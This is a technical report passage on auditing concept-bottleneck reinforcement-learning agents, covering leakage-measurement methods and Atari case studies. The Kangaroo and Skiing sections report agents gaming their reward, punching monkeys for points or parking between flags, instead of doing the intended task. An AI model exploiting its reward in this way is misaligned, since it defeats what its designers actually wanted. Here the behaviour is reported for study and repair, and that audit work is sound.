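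In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen reports running this test on a team of reinforcement-learning agents. He took the trained policies from Clean Up, the game about apples and a polluted river, and replaced all the agents' concept values with the true ones at each step. He measured average reward over 100 trajectories for each of five random seeds. The reward fell by a "very slight" amount, which the thesis plots but does not state as a number. Grupen concludes that some leakage may exist but that the agents mostly encode the true concept values.

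That reading is reasonable, but the result has other possible explanations. f may have adapted to its predictor's usual errors, which could explain the whole of the small loss without any leakage. There could also be more leakage than the result suggests. Each agent sees only the 5 × 5 cells around it, but the true values include the position of the nearest apple even when it is out of view. This extra information could raise the reward and offset part of a larger loss.

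This masking was strong in the tag game, where correcting the predictor's mistakes helped the real robots far more than any loss of hidden information hurt them. Training can also make the test easier to pass. Parisini and colleagues found that some models given true concept values at random during training respond better to interventions even though they leak more.

### Rounding the predictions

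Rounding separates the effect of losing fine detail from the effect of correcting mistakes. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, did this for classifiers that sort drawings of robots into two fictional types by their body parts. They first replaced predicted concepts with true values, then repeated the test with the model's own predictions rounded to "present" or "absent", which left every yes/no answer unchanged. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots whose concepts they replaced.

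| Model | Own predictions, rounded | True values |
|---|---|---|
| Plain bottleneck, accurate concept labels | 0.0 | +25.4 |
| Vector for each concept, accurate labels | −16.4 | +18.0 |
| Plain bottleneck, labels from an image-text model | −11.3 | −14.7 |
| Plain bottleneck, concepts written by a language model | −7.8 | −7.8 |

In the last two rows, rounding alone lowered accuracy about as much as substituting the true values. Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that these models relied on information in the fine detail of their concept outputs. The second row is more relevant to Grupen's test. Substituting true values raised that model's accuracy by 18 points, so the test would not have detected hidden information, even though rounding the model's own concept outputs lowered its accuracy by 16 points.

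The damage can be much larger on real photographs. In a single run with 25 bird species, correcting every concept lowered the accuracy of a model with automatically labelled concepts from 84.8% to 44.5%. The same corrections raised the accuracy of a model with human labels from 39.6% to 70.6%.

An auditor can round a policy's concept values to zero or one and measure the return, which requires no labels. If the return does not fall, f does not need the fine detail, but it may still exploit rare wrong predictions in spare concepts. If the return falls, f may have been using a hidden code or the predictor's uncertainty, or it may perform badly because it has never received exact zeros and ones. Retraining f on the rounded values, with the predictor frozen, would test this last possibility. If the return recovers, the missing detail was not essential.

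For a numeric concept, the auditor can round the value to coarser and coarser steps. If a Pong policy's performance collapses when the ball's height is rounded to the nearest pixel, the policy is probably using other information encoded in the decimals, because a tenth of a pixel hardly matters when the paddle is many pixels tall.

### Shuffling concept values

A more selective test keeps the predictor's usual errors and removes only the information that predictions contain beyond the true values. The auditor first records predictions in many states and groups them by the concept's true value. In a new run, the auditor replaces each prediction with a random one from the group with the same true value.

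In the Pong example, every stored prediction for a ball at height 80 would be 90, so the shuffle would change neither the predictions nor the return. If the prediction were 90.1 when the opponent's paddle was high and 89.9 when it was low, the shuffle would destroy the code. This test could therefore distinguish two of the explanations for the drop in Clean Up. One flaw is that real errors often persist for several frames, while random draws jump from one frame to the next. The auditor can reduce the jumping by replacing short sequences of predictions instead of single ones.

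A concept that the task does not require is easier to test. In Pong, the current score should not affect where the paddle goes. Without any labels, the auditor can shuffle the predicted score across all recorded states or fix it at its average. If the return falls, either the "score" carries other information or the designer was wrong to call it irrelevant. If the return does not fall, the test clears only that concept, and only if no other concept carries the same information. If two concepts both encode the opponent's paddle, f may still perform well when either one is shuffled, but not when both are.

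Researchers also test irrelevant concepts by training a new predictor of the task label on those concepts alone. For a policy, this means training a new f and comparing it with an agent that receives no information. The baseline is necessary because some games are easy to win without information about the position. One Go agent, for example, won 98% of its games with every position in a single cluster.

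*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* extends this idea to the whole list of concepts with a measure called LEAK. It sorts the k concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first. For each ℓ from 1 to k, it trains one linear classifier on the true values of the first ℓ concepts and another on their predicted values. The gap is the predicted-value classifier's F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) minus the true-value classifier's. Then

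LEAK = Σ max(gap, 0) / (k × Z)

where Z is 1 minus the average F1 score with true values. Z scales the result so that the maximum is 1.

Take three concepts, with these invented F1 scores:

| Concepts used | True values | Predicted values | Positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0 |

The average with true values is 0.667, so Z = 0.333 and LEAK = 0.35 / (3 × 0.333) = 0.35. With all three concepts, the predictions look slightly worse than the true values, and the leak is visible only in the smaller sets of concepts. LEAK requires true labels and can fail to detect information that a linear classifier cannot extract.

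### Comparing with a policy that has the true concepts

A model that does better than its concepts allow must be getting information from somewhere else. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* turns this into a measure of *surplus accuracy*:

Λ = max(model's accuracy − best possible accuracy from true concepts, 0)

For a policy, the auditor can use return instead. In the earlier toy case, the leaking policy got a return of 1.0, but the true concept allowed at most 0.5, so its surplus return is 0.5.

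In a real game, nobody knows the best possible return from the true concepts. Training a reference policy on them with PPO gives only an estimate, which may be too low because training can stop improving early. Suppose the audited policy gets a return of 95 and three reference policies get 70, 82 and 94. The audited policy beats the references' average by 13, but the best reference shows that the true concepts are enough for a return of at least 94. Each reference policy should also have the same memory as the audited policy and at least as much training.

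When the concept list is nearly complete, a zero surplus is only weak evidence that a policy carries no hidden information, as with the x-ray models that used all ten concepts. The same applies to LICORICE's policies, whose reward never visibly exceeded that of PPO with true concepts. The measure is most useful when the designer knows that something is missing from the list.

A surplus also cannot show leakage in a policy with a residual, because the residual can raise the return above the ceiling by design. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* makes an exception for such models.

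### Measuring the information

The *entropy* H(A) measures uncertainty about A and is 1 bit for a fair coin flip. *Mutual information* I(A; B) is the amount by which knowing B reduces that uncertainty. Parisini and colleagues use both to define two leakage scores.

*Concepts-task leakage* (CTL) compares how much a predicted concept ĉᵢ and its true value cᵢ each reveal about the task label y:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

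*Interconcept leakage* (ICL) compares how much two predicted concepts reveal about each other with how much their true values do:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

The overall CTL is an average over concepts, and the overall ICL is an average over pairs. A CTL of 0.05 means the average predicted concept supplies an extra 5% of the information needed to determine the label.

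CTL's correlation with the intervention score ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 across eight data sets. Both scores were close to zero for models with binarised concepts and independent training. The older Oracle Impurity Score, which involves training a small network for each pair of concepts to predict one from the other, indicated leakage even in those models. The correlations are encouraging, but the intervention score is an imperfect standard because a leaking model can pass the intervention test.

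Skirzyński and colleagues applied CTL and ICL to four kinds of model on the robot drawings, with one training seed:

| Model | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Plain bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Vector for each concept | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probability distribution for each concept | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based model | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The energy-based model's concept values score near zero for extra information only because the model bypasses them. Until someone intervenes, it predicts the label directly from an encoding of the image, so its predictions don't depend on extra information in the concept values. A policy with a residual could get the same score while making every decision from the residual. The auditor should therefore first check which inputs can affect the action, then measure the information in all of them.

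A positive score can also mislead, because it measures information that f may not use. The plain bottleneck had a CTL of 0.052, yet rounding its concepts did not change its accuracy. Skirzyński and colleagues found a clearer case in the model with a vector for each concept. They tested it on robots whose types of feet were missing from training. A separate classifier trained on these robots' vectors was at least 99% accurate at telling whether the feet were pointed. A classifier trained on familiar feet was only 30% to 90% accurate on the new ones, depending on the seed, and the model itself made little use of the information.

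CTL can also miss a leak when the predictor makes mistakes. Suppose a true concept supplies 30% of the information about the label, errors reduce this to 20%, and hidden information adds 10% back. The two effects cancel, and CTL is zero.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid this cancellation by measuring what the predictions add once the true concepts are known:

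I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

They estimate the right-hand side with two classifiers. One predicts y from the true concepts c, and the other predicts y from both c and the predicted concepts ĉ. Each classifier's average −log(probability assigned to the correct y) on new data estimates the remaining uncertainty about y. The first classifier's average minus the second's is the estimated leakage.

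Makonnen and colleagues tested this estimator on artificial data with 30 levels of planted leakage. The estimates generally moved in the right direction, but their size and stability depended on the set-up:

- XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, gave the most reliable estimates. A simple neural network became erratic with noisy data, and random forests often barely responded to the amount of leakage.
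- Estimates were generally higher with 50 concepts than with 200. They followed the planted leakage more closely with 2,500 input features than with 500.
- Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity. This can happen when the second classifier overfits its additional inputs.

These results make it risky to compare scores between policies with different numbers of concepts. Parisini and colleagues point out a related problem for concepts represented by vectors, which is that the bias in mutual information estimates depends on dimension. They therefore do not subtract a score for a single true value from a score for a vector. The ranking of the plain and vector models in the table above needs the same caution.

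An auditor can estimate some of this bias by shuffling the predictions among states with the same true concepts and rerunning the estimator. The shuffled predictions contain no hidden information, so the estimate should be zero. If it is 0.04 bits, an estimate of 0.05 bits on the original predictions is not evidence of a leak.

### Choosing a target for a policy

The formulas need a label y, but a policy has no correct answers to use as labels. The policy's own action is a poor substitute because it is computed from the predicted concepts, so they will always help to predict it.

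Suppose the predictor gets "the ball is above the paddle" wrong at random in 10% of states, and the agent moves up whenever the predicted value is "true". Knowing only the true value leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the action, and knowing the predicted value removes all of it. The estimated leakage would be 0.47 bits, although the predictor has only made random mistakes.

A *reference action* avoids this problem. It is the action a strong agent with access to the full state would choose in the same situation. Random mistakes carry no information about the reference action, so they do not count as leakage.

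An invented example has 400 recorded Pong states, all with the ball above the paddle. In 100 of them, the ball is about to bounce off the top wall, so the reference agent moves down.

| Predicted value | Reference moves up | Reference moves down |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 280 | 20 |
| About 0.95 | 20 | 80 |

Every prediction rounds to "true", so the concept is 100% accurate here. From the true value alone, the chance that "up" is right is 75%, which leaves H(a* | c) = 0.811 bits of uncertainty about the reference action a*. When the predicted value is about 0.99, the chance rises to 93%, and 0.353 bits remain. When it is about 0.95, the chance is 20%, and 0.722 bits remain. The average is

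H(a* | ĉ, c) = 0.75 × 0.353 + 0.25 × 0.722 = 0.446 bits

The leakage is therefore 0.811 − 0.446, or about 0.37 bits, which is 45% of the information about the right action that the concept leaves out. After rounding, all 400 predictions are the same, so the leakage is zero. The auditor would repeat the calculation for states in which the ball is below the paddle and average the two results, weighted by the number of states in each group. With a long list of concepts, few states have the same true values for every concept, so the auditor has to use classifiers like those of Makonnen and colleagues instead of counting.

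In many Pong frames the agent's action hardly matters, so the reference action is close to arbitrary. Using reference Q-values instead gives more weight to the states where the choice matters. The auditor can take the gap Q(s, up) − Q(s, down) as the target and measure how much the concept predictions improve an estimate of it. If the gap is +0.6 in states where "up" is better and −0.6 in the others, the mean squared error is 0.27 with the true concept alone and about 0.12 when the predicted concept value is added.

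The reference agent has to be good at the task, since information that would help only a better player will not show up in its actions. If the auditor suspects a specific leak, it is better to use the suspected information itself as y. For example, to test whether the ball's "height" encodes the position of the opponent's paddle, the auditor can use that position as y. In either case, the classifiers should train and test on different episodes, because neighbouring frames are so similar that a classifier could score well by memorising them.

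A positive result shows that the predictions contain hidden information. The auditor can test whether f uses it by shuffling the predictions among states with the same true concept value and checking whether the return falls.

### When true labels are scarce

A simulator supplies the true labels, so an auditor can run every test there. On a robot, replacing predictions requires a correct value for every concept at every step, which may require something like the motion-capture system in the tag experiments. Estimating mutual information requires labels only for recorded states, and people can add those labels at their own pace. Makonnen and colleagues used between 500 and 10,000 examples, and their estimates became steadier with more data.

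A language model could supply the labels, but its average accuracy doesn't reliably predict whether the test will work. In the robot drawings, a language model and a simulated expert each answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly. The expert's corrections gave the plain bottleneck 42% of the improvement from perfect corrections, while the language model's gave only 11%. The language model's errors were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting, and it answered that question correctly only half the time. When Skirzyński and colleagues swapped the two sets of answers about knees, the improvements swapped too.

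An auditor who used such labels in a substitution test could mistake the labeller's errors for leakage. Checking a few hundred labels by hand, separately for each concept, would reveal such a weakness. Without trustworthy labels, the auditor can still round the predictions and shuffle irrelevant concepts, but these tests cannot show whether a concept's value matches its name.

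## Finding and correcting shortcuts

A policy can learn to rely on the wrong concept even when its concept values carry no hidden information. For example, the value labelled "height of the opponent's paddle" may encode only that height, but the agent may be steering by it when the designer expected it to steer by the ball. A bottleneck should make this kind of mistake easy to find, because the quantity that determines the action is labelled.

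Delfosse and colleagues describe three Atari games in which SCoBots behaved in unintended ways, and they repaired each agent by changing its concepts or its reward. The Pong agent used the wrong object, the Kangaroo agent earned its points in the wrong way, and the Skiing agent could not connect its reward with the actions that earned it.

### Pong: following the opponent

The SCoBot trained on the full list of concepts beats Pong's built-in opponent by about 17 points a game, so its score gives no reason to suspect a problem. Delfosse and colleagues found the problem by tracing one decision through the agent's decision tree. The decision depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles, and the ball's position seemed to have almost no effect.

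An agent can stay roughly level with the ball by staying level with the opponent's paddle, because the game moves that paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it. Delfosse and colleagues had a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames, and found a Pearson correlation of 99.6%. They add that the ball flickers on the screen, which would make the paddle the more reliable cue. That explanation fits agents that work from pixels better than SCoBots, which get the ball's position from the game's memory.

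For both PPO and DQN deep agents, importance maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as a viewer would expect for a competent player. The maps did highlight the opponent's paddle, but they could not show whether the agent used the paddle's position to aim past it or simply copied its height.

Delfosse and colleagues tested the idea on versions of Pong from *HackAtari* (2024), a collection of modified Atari games. In one version, the opponent still plays, but its paddle is invisible. Deep agents and SCoBots trained on the ordinary game both fell to about the level of random play. A DQN agent that had easily beaten the opponent could no longer return the ball.

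Delfosse and colleagues fixed this by removing the opponent from the list of objects and training a new agent, which took under six hours. The new agent scored 17.5, compared with 17.2 before, so ignoring the opponent did not lower its score. They explain that it can win with steep shots that the opponent has trouble reaching. They also report that it copes with the invisible opponent, which is guaranteed because the opponent's paddle is not among its inputs.

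SCoBots also let a designer prune more narrowly, by removing a property such as colour, a relation such as distance, the use of a relation on one particular pair of objects, or an action. In Pong, removing only the distance between the paddles might not have been enough, because a neural action selector can recompute it from their heights unless one paddle is pruned entirely.

A reward can discourage a shortcut while leaving the concept in place. In a separate experiment, Delfosse and colleagues gave the agent extra reward for keeping its paddle close to the ball's height. They mainly wanted to speed up learning, because a random player needs about 2,230 steps to win a point. They estimated that only 3% of attempts produce a winning shot, since the ball has to hit the outer three pixels at either end of the paddle and then get past the opponent. At about 60 steps per attempt, the first success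 would take about 2,000 steps on average, close to the measured figure. The extra reward cut the wait to about 820 steps.

In the experiments, agents trained this way did not rely on the opponent either. But the opponent's height was still one of their inputs, so the reward does not guarantee that agents will ignore it. Pruning that input guarantees this, as long as no other input carries the same information.

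### How far the Pong test can be trusted

Delfosse and colleagues drew a specific hypothesis from the tree and tested it in the altered game. Neither the tree nor the altered game would be convincing alone. A path through the tree explains one action in one frame, and the path for the next frame may include a condition on the ball. It would help to know how often each object determines the action over whole games.

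The agents had never played without a visible opponent, so some of the drop after hiding the paddle could come from the unfamiliar input. For an agent that works from a list of objects, the result also depends on which number represents a missing object. The related system of Grandien and colleagues uses zero. In Pong, zero would place the opponent above any position the agent's own paddle can reach, so an agent that followed the opponent would go to the top and stay there. An agent that usually relied on the ball, and only occasionally on the opponent, might fail this test too.

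*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes a second altered version, which keeps every object on the screen. A program reads the ball's horizontal speed from the game's memory and, while the ball is travelling towards the agent, keeps resetting the opponent's vertical position to its previous value. The opponent therefore stands still from the moment it hits the ball until the agent returns it. An agent that copies the opponent's vertical position will then wait at the height where the ball was hit instead of where it will arrive.

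Delfosse and colleagues used this version as well, and cite it as further evidence against the importance maps. Blüml and colleagues ran it on agents from six deep-learning algorithms, without retraining them, and measured the change relative to random play:

change = [(altered score − random) − (original score − random)] / |original score − random|

Each random score comes from the same version of the game as the score beside it. In Pong, random play scores −20.6 in both versions. When PPO's score falls from 18 to −15, its lead over random play shrinks from 38.6 points to 5.6, a change of −85%. The percentages below are calculated from the rounded scores.

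| Player | Ordinary Pong | Opponent stands still | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | −86% |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | −85% |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | −10% |
| PPO, background masked out | 18 | 12 | −16% |
| People | −15.2 | −12.2 | +55% |

The other three algorithms lost between 70% and 93%. These results make the shortcut much more plausible, because most agents still perform far worse when no object is missing. They also show that agents don't always learn the shortcut. Performance barely dropped for IMPALA, which gathers experience from many copies of the game at once and here uses a different network. It also barely dropped for the PPO agent that saw the objects against a blank background, although that agent could see the opponent clearly.

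The second version is still only a partial answer to the worry about unfamiliar inputs, because the *combination* of positions is new. A rough calculation shows how new. If the heights were spread evenly over 156 pixels, their standard deviation would be about 45 pixels. With a correlation of 0.996, the ball's height would then predict the opponent's to within about

45 × √(1 − 0.996²) ≈ 4 pixels

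An opponent that stands still may be 100 pixels above or below the ball, which rarely happened in training, so even an agent that relied mostly on the ball's position might behave oddly.

With a concept bottleneck, an auditor can run a gentler test than hiding the opponent. The auditor shifts the opponent's height by 4 pixels in many recorded frames, then does the same with the ball's height, and counts how often each shift changes the action. Both shifts stay within what the agent has experienced. When hiding the opponent, it would also help to hide something irrelevant, such as the displayed score, as a control. If that hurts the agent just as much, the agent is fragile in general, and the auditor learns little about its reliance on the opponent.

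The 99.6% figure comes from a random agent's games. A skilled agent hits shots that the opponent cannot follow, so the two heights may agree less closely in its games, which would make the 4-pixel shift too small. The auditor should therefore measure the spread again in the games of the agent under test.

Delfosse and colleagues call the Pong shortcut "previously unknown", but this report has no independent support for that claim. Blüml and colleagues credit the same paper with the discovery, but the two papers share a last author, Kristian Kersting. The claim is also limited to Pong, since Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that the same type of failure had already appeared in CoinRun.

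### Kangaroo: a score that pays for fighting

Pruning concepts cannot fix the fault in Kangaroo, because the game's score rewards punching monkeys more than reaching the joey.

Delfosse and colleagues instead added a reward for progress towards the joey. They say it is based on the distance to the joey, but the code they print never computes that distance. It works out which floor the kangaroo is on, rewards steps to the left on some floors and to the right on others, and gives a smaller reward for each pixel of upward movement. The directions alternate because the route zigzags from floor to floor. A step the wrong way subtracts as much reward as a step the right way adds, so pacing back and forth gains nothing.

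With this reward, the guided SCoBots reached a level-completion score of 100%. The deep agents and the unguided SCoBots did not complete the level, although their game scores were relatively high.

The repair worked, but the bottleneck did little to help diagnose the problem. Anyone watching the agent stand on the bottom floor punching monkeys can see that something is wrong. The mistake only shows in the agent's behavior over a whole game, and reading its decisions one at a time might even hide it, because "punch if a monkey is close" is also a sensible rule for a kangaroo on its way to the joey.

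The concepts made the new reward easy to write because the kangaroo's position was already available as a number. The same few lines of code could have rewarded a deep agent, but Delfosse and colleagues gave the extra reward only to SCoBots. The guided agent also had fewer concepts and actions than the unguided one, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward. Because the reward more or less specifies which way to walk, it would mislead the agent on a level with a different layout.

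Blüml and colleagues measured how much ordinary agents depend on fighting by removing the monkeys and the coconuts, which left a safe walk to the joey with fruit along the way.

| Player | Ordinary Kangaroo | No monkeys or coconuts |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 9,669 | 19 |
| PPO | 13,525 | 0 |
| IMPALA | 6,244 | 0 |
| People | 460 | 2,431 |

None of the six deep algorithms scored more than 81 in the safe version. These agents had trained for 200 million frames, ten times as long as those of Delfosse and colleagues, and had become very good at fighting instead of reaching the joey. The guided SCoBot does reach the joey but scores only 4,050 in the ordinary game, so someone who picked an agent by its score would pick one that fights.

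The test has the same limitation as hiding the opponent in Pong, since an agent trained with monkeys always present may behave strangely without them. It also cannot distinguish a bad reward from a shortcut. An agent would score zero in the safe version whether it had learned exactly what the score rewards or had learned to climb but used the monkeys as landmarks. Here the game's rules resolve the ambiguity, because anyone can add up the points for punching.

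### Skiing: an agent that parked between the flags

In Skiing, the agent receives a time penalty of between 3 and 7 points at every step. The reward for passing through gates comes only at the end, in proportion to the number passed. This delay makes it hard for PPO to credit the earlier moves that led to the reward. Discounting makes it harder, because at γ = 0.99 a reward 500 steps away is weighted at only about 0.7% of its value.

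Delfosse and colleagues first added a reward based on the horizontal distances to the next two flags, to steer the skier between them. The agent went between the flags and stopped there, because the extra reward was high at that spot and gave it no incentive to continue down the slope.

They then added a reward for speed, which a stationary skier does not earn. In the version they describe for the main experiments, the other part of the reward also depends on progress towards the flags. At one point per pixel of progress, a skier who starts 40 pixels from the middle of a gate earns 40 points for reaching it, however long the skier then stays. If the reward were instead one point per step in the gate, the skier would earn 400 points by staying for 400 steps.

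With both terms, the guided SCoBots averaged −6,530, compared with −23,004 for unguided ones. The guided agents closed about 83% of the gap between random and human play. Delfosse and colleagues describe this as reaching human scores, which slightly overstates the result, and the standard deviation of 3,326 is large. As in Kangaroo, they changed the concepts along with the reward.

The parked skier shows that an agent will find whatever behaviour scores best on its reward, even when that reward is written in terms of concepts and is easy to read. Mao and colleagues' robot made much the same mistake when it stayed close to an object to keep its mask large. Both mistakes could have happened with perfectly accurate concept values.

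In Skiing, the agent scored below random play, so the original fault was evident without the bottleneck. The decision tree was useful after the repair, when it showed that the agent steered by its distance to a flag. Pong is the only one of the three cases where reading the policy exposed a problem that was not visible in either the score or ordinary play.

### Do concept agents cope better with simplified games?

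We cannot tell from one exposed shortcut whether concept-based agents have fewer shortcuts than other agents. Blüml and colleagues come closest to answering this question. Their collection had grown to more than 224 variations of over 33 Atari games, and they tested agents on 17 of those games.

Most of the variations make the game easier, or at least no harder. An agent that does badly on a game that people find easier must have learned something narrower than the skill that people use, whereas poor performance on a harder game may be due to the added difficulty.

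Blüml and colleagues checked which version of a game people find easier by analysing the scores of 128 online participants on 15 games, each with one variation. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the altered version for 15. Scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, though practice may explain some of the improvement because the altered version always came last. The confidence intervals for the two versions of Pong overlap, but the score in Kangaroo rose fivefold, which is hard to explain by practice.

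SCoBots had the smallest overall drop of all the agents, about 20%, and lost less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. But object-based agents, including SCoBots, still had large drops on most of the variations that change gameplay. Blüml and colleagues conclude that working with objects helps but is not enough.

Some of this advantage comes from the input. Recolouring the player in Boxing reduced the ordinary PPO agent's score from 99 to −1, while colour changes had very little effect on the agents that receive objects as symbols. A program that reads a boxer's position from memory gets the same position whatever colour the boxer is. This is a benefit of using positions, but it does not show whether the action selector uses the right ones. A SCoBot with a learned detector might fail the same colour test if the detector no longer recognised the boxer.

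A relative drop also makes weak agents look better than they are, because an agent that barely beats random play has little to lose. The study's description of its SCoBots also does not specify whether they were guided or unguided. This matters a lot in Pong, where the guided agent has no access to the opponent and so could not imitate it.

I also think Blüml and colleagues go too far when they treat the drops as proof that agents consistently rely on shortcuts. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road. In a variation where all the cars stand still, PPO's score fell from 31 to about 8, while people's rose from 18 to 36. But an agent that had correctly learned to wait for each car to pass might wait forever behind a car that never moves. Under this report's definition, that would be poor generalisation rather than a shortcut, because the agent would have used the right object for the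 right reason but learned a rule that did not cover parked cars.

A drop in score does not show which of these two explanations is correct, and for a deep agent there is little other evidence. For a SCoBot, someone can read the branch of the tree that keeps the chicken waiting. If the branch tests the distance to the next car, the rule needs to take the car's speed into account. If it tests something unrelated to the traffic in that lane, the agent has a shortcut. Blüml and colleagues do not report reading the trees this way for the games where SCoBots failed. Doing so would be a natural next experiment.

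### Shortcuts that a bottleneck cannot show

The Pong shortcut was relatively easy to find because the opponent's paddle was on the concept list, its position came from the game's memory, and the relations were fixed functions. If any of these conditions were different, the same shortcut could go unnoticed.

A decision tree can include only the concepts on its list. In a policy with a residual, the opponent's height could affect actions through the residual without being on that list. Even without a residual, a listed concept can stand in for something unlisted. In the maze of Suau and colleagues, the agent's location came to stand for the coloured signal it had seen at the start. The rule "at this location, turn left" would accurately describe the policy, but a reader could not tell that the location stood for the signal.

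The shortcut can also be in the concept predictor. For example, a learned ball detector for Pong might have trouble with the flickering ball. On ordinary frames, it could do well by reporting the height of the opponent's paddle as the height of the ball, since the two are nearly always within a few pixels. The tree would then appear to follow the ball, as the designer intended, but the agent would still fail when the opponent stood still. Pruning the opponent from the concept list would not help, because the opponent would still be in the detector's input image. To catch this, an auditor has to measure the detector's accuracy on frames where the ball and the opponent are far apart.

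After a designer prunes a concept, such as the opponent's position, joint training may encode the same information in another concept's value. A pruned policy therefore needs new leakage tests, even if the original passed them. SCoBots avoid this problem because reward cannot change their concepts.

Distillation adds a further gap, because the tree may not reproduce a shortcut that the original network uses only in rare states.

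The opposite error is at least as likely in Pong. On ordinary frames, "level with the ball" and "level with the opponent" are nearly the same condition, so a tree can imitate the network about equally well with either. If the network used the ball, the tree could still use the opponent because that split fitted the recorded actions slightly better. The tree would then have a shortcut that the network never had. Finding out which of the two learned the shortcut requires running both on the altered game.

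Finally, some failures can't be found in any single decision. The fighting kangaroo and the parked skier could have accurate concepts and reasonable-looking rules. To find such failures, a person has to look at the behavior those rules produce over a whole game and compare it with what the designer wanted.

### A short audit

The following order puts the cheapest checks first. It combines the steps that worked in these cases with the controls that they lacked.

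1. Write down the intended goal as something countable other than the score, such as rescues or gates passed. Count it over many games, and watch some of them. This would catch both Kangaroo and Skiing.
2. Record which concepts decide the action in each frame, over whole games. For a tree, count the tests on the path that leads to each action. For a network, shift each concept slightly and count how often the action changes.
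3. For every concept that matters often, check what else it correlates with in the agent's own games. Include quantities that are not on the concept list. A correlation near 100% means that ordinary play cannot show which of the two the agent needs.
4. Break that correlation in an altered game, preferably without removing any object. Alter something irrelevant as a control, and compare the two drops.
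5. In the altered game, compare the predicted concepts with true values. If the predictions are wrong only there, the shortcut may be in the predictor. Run the leakage tests too, and test any residual separately.
6. Run these checks on the policy that will actually be used. If a tree explains a network, test both.
7. Match the repair to the fault. Prune the concept if the agent uses the wrong feature, retrain the predictor on frames that break the correlation if the predictor does, and change the reward if the score pays for the wrong behaviour.
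8. Train the agent again and repeat the audit from the start, with at least one altered game that played no part in designing the repair.
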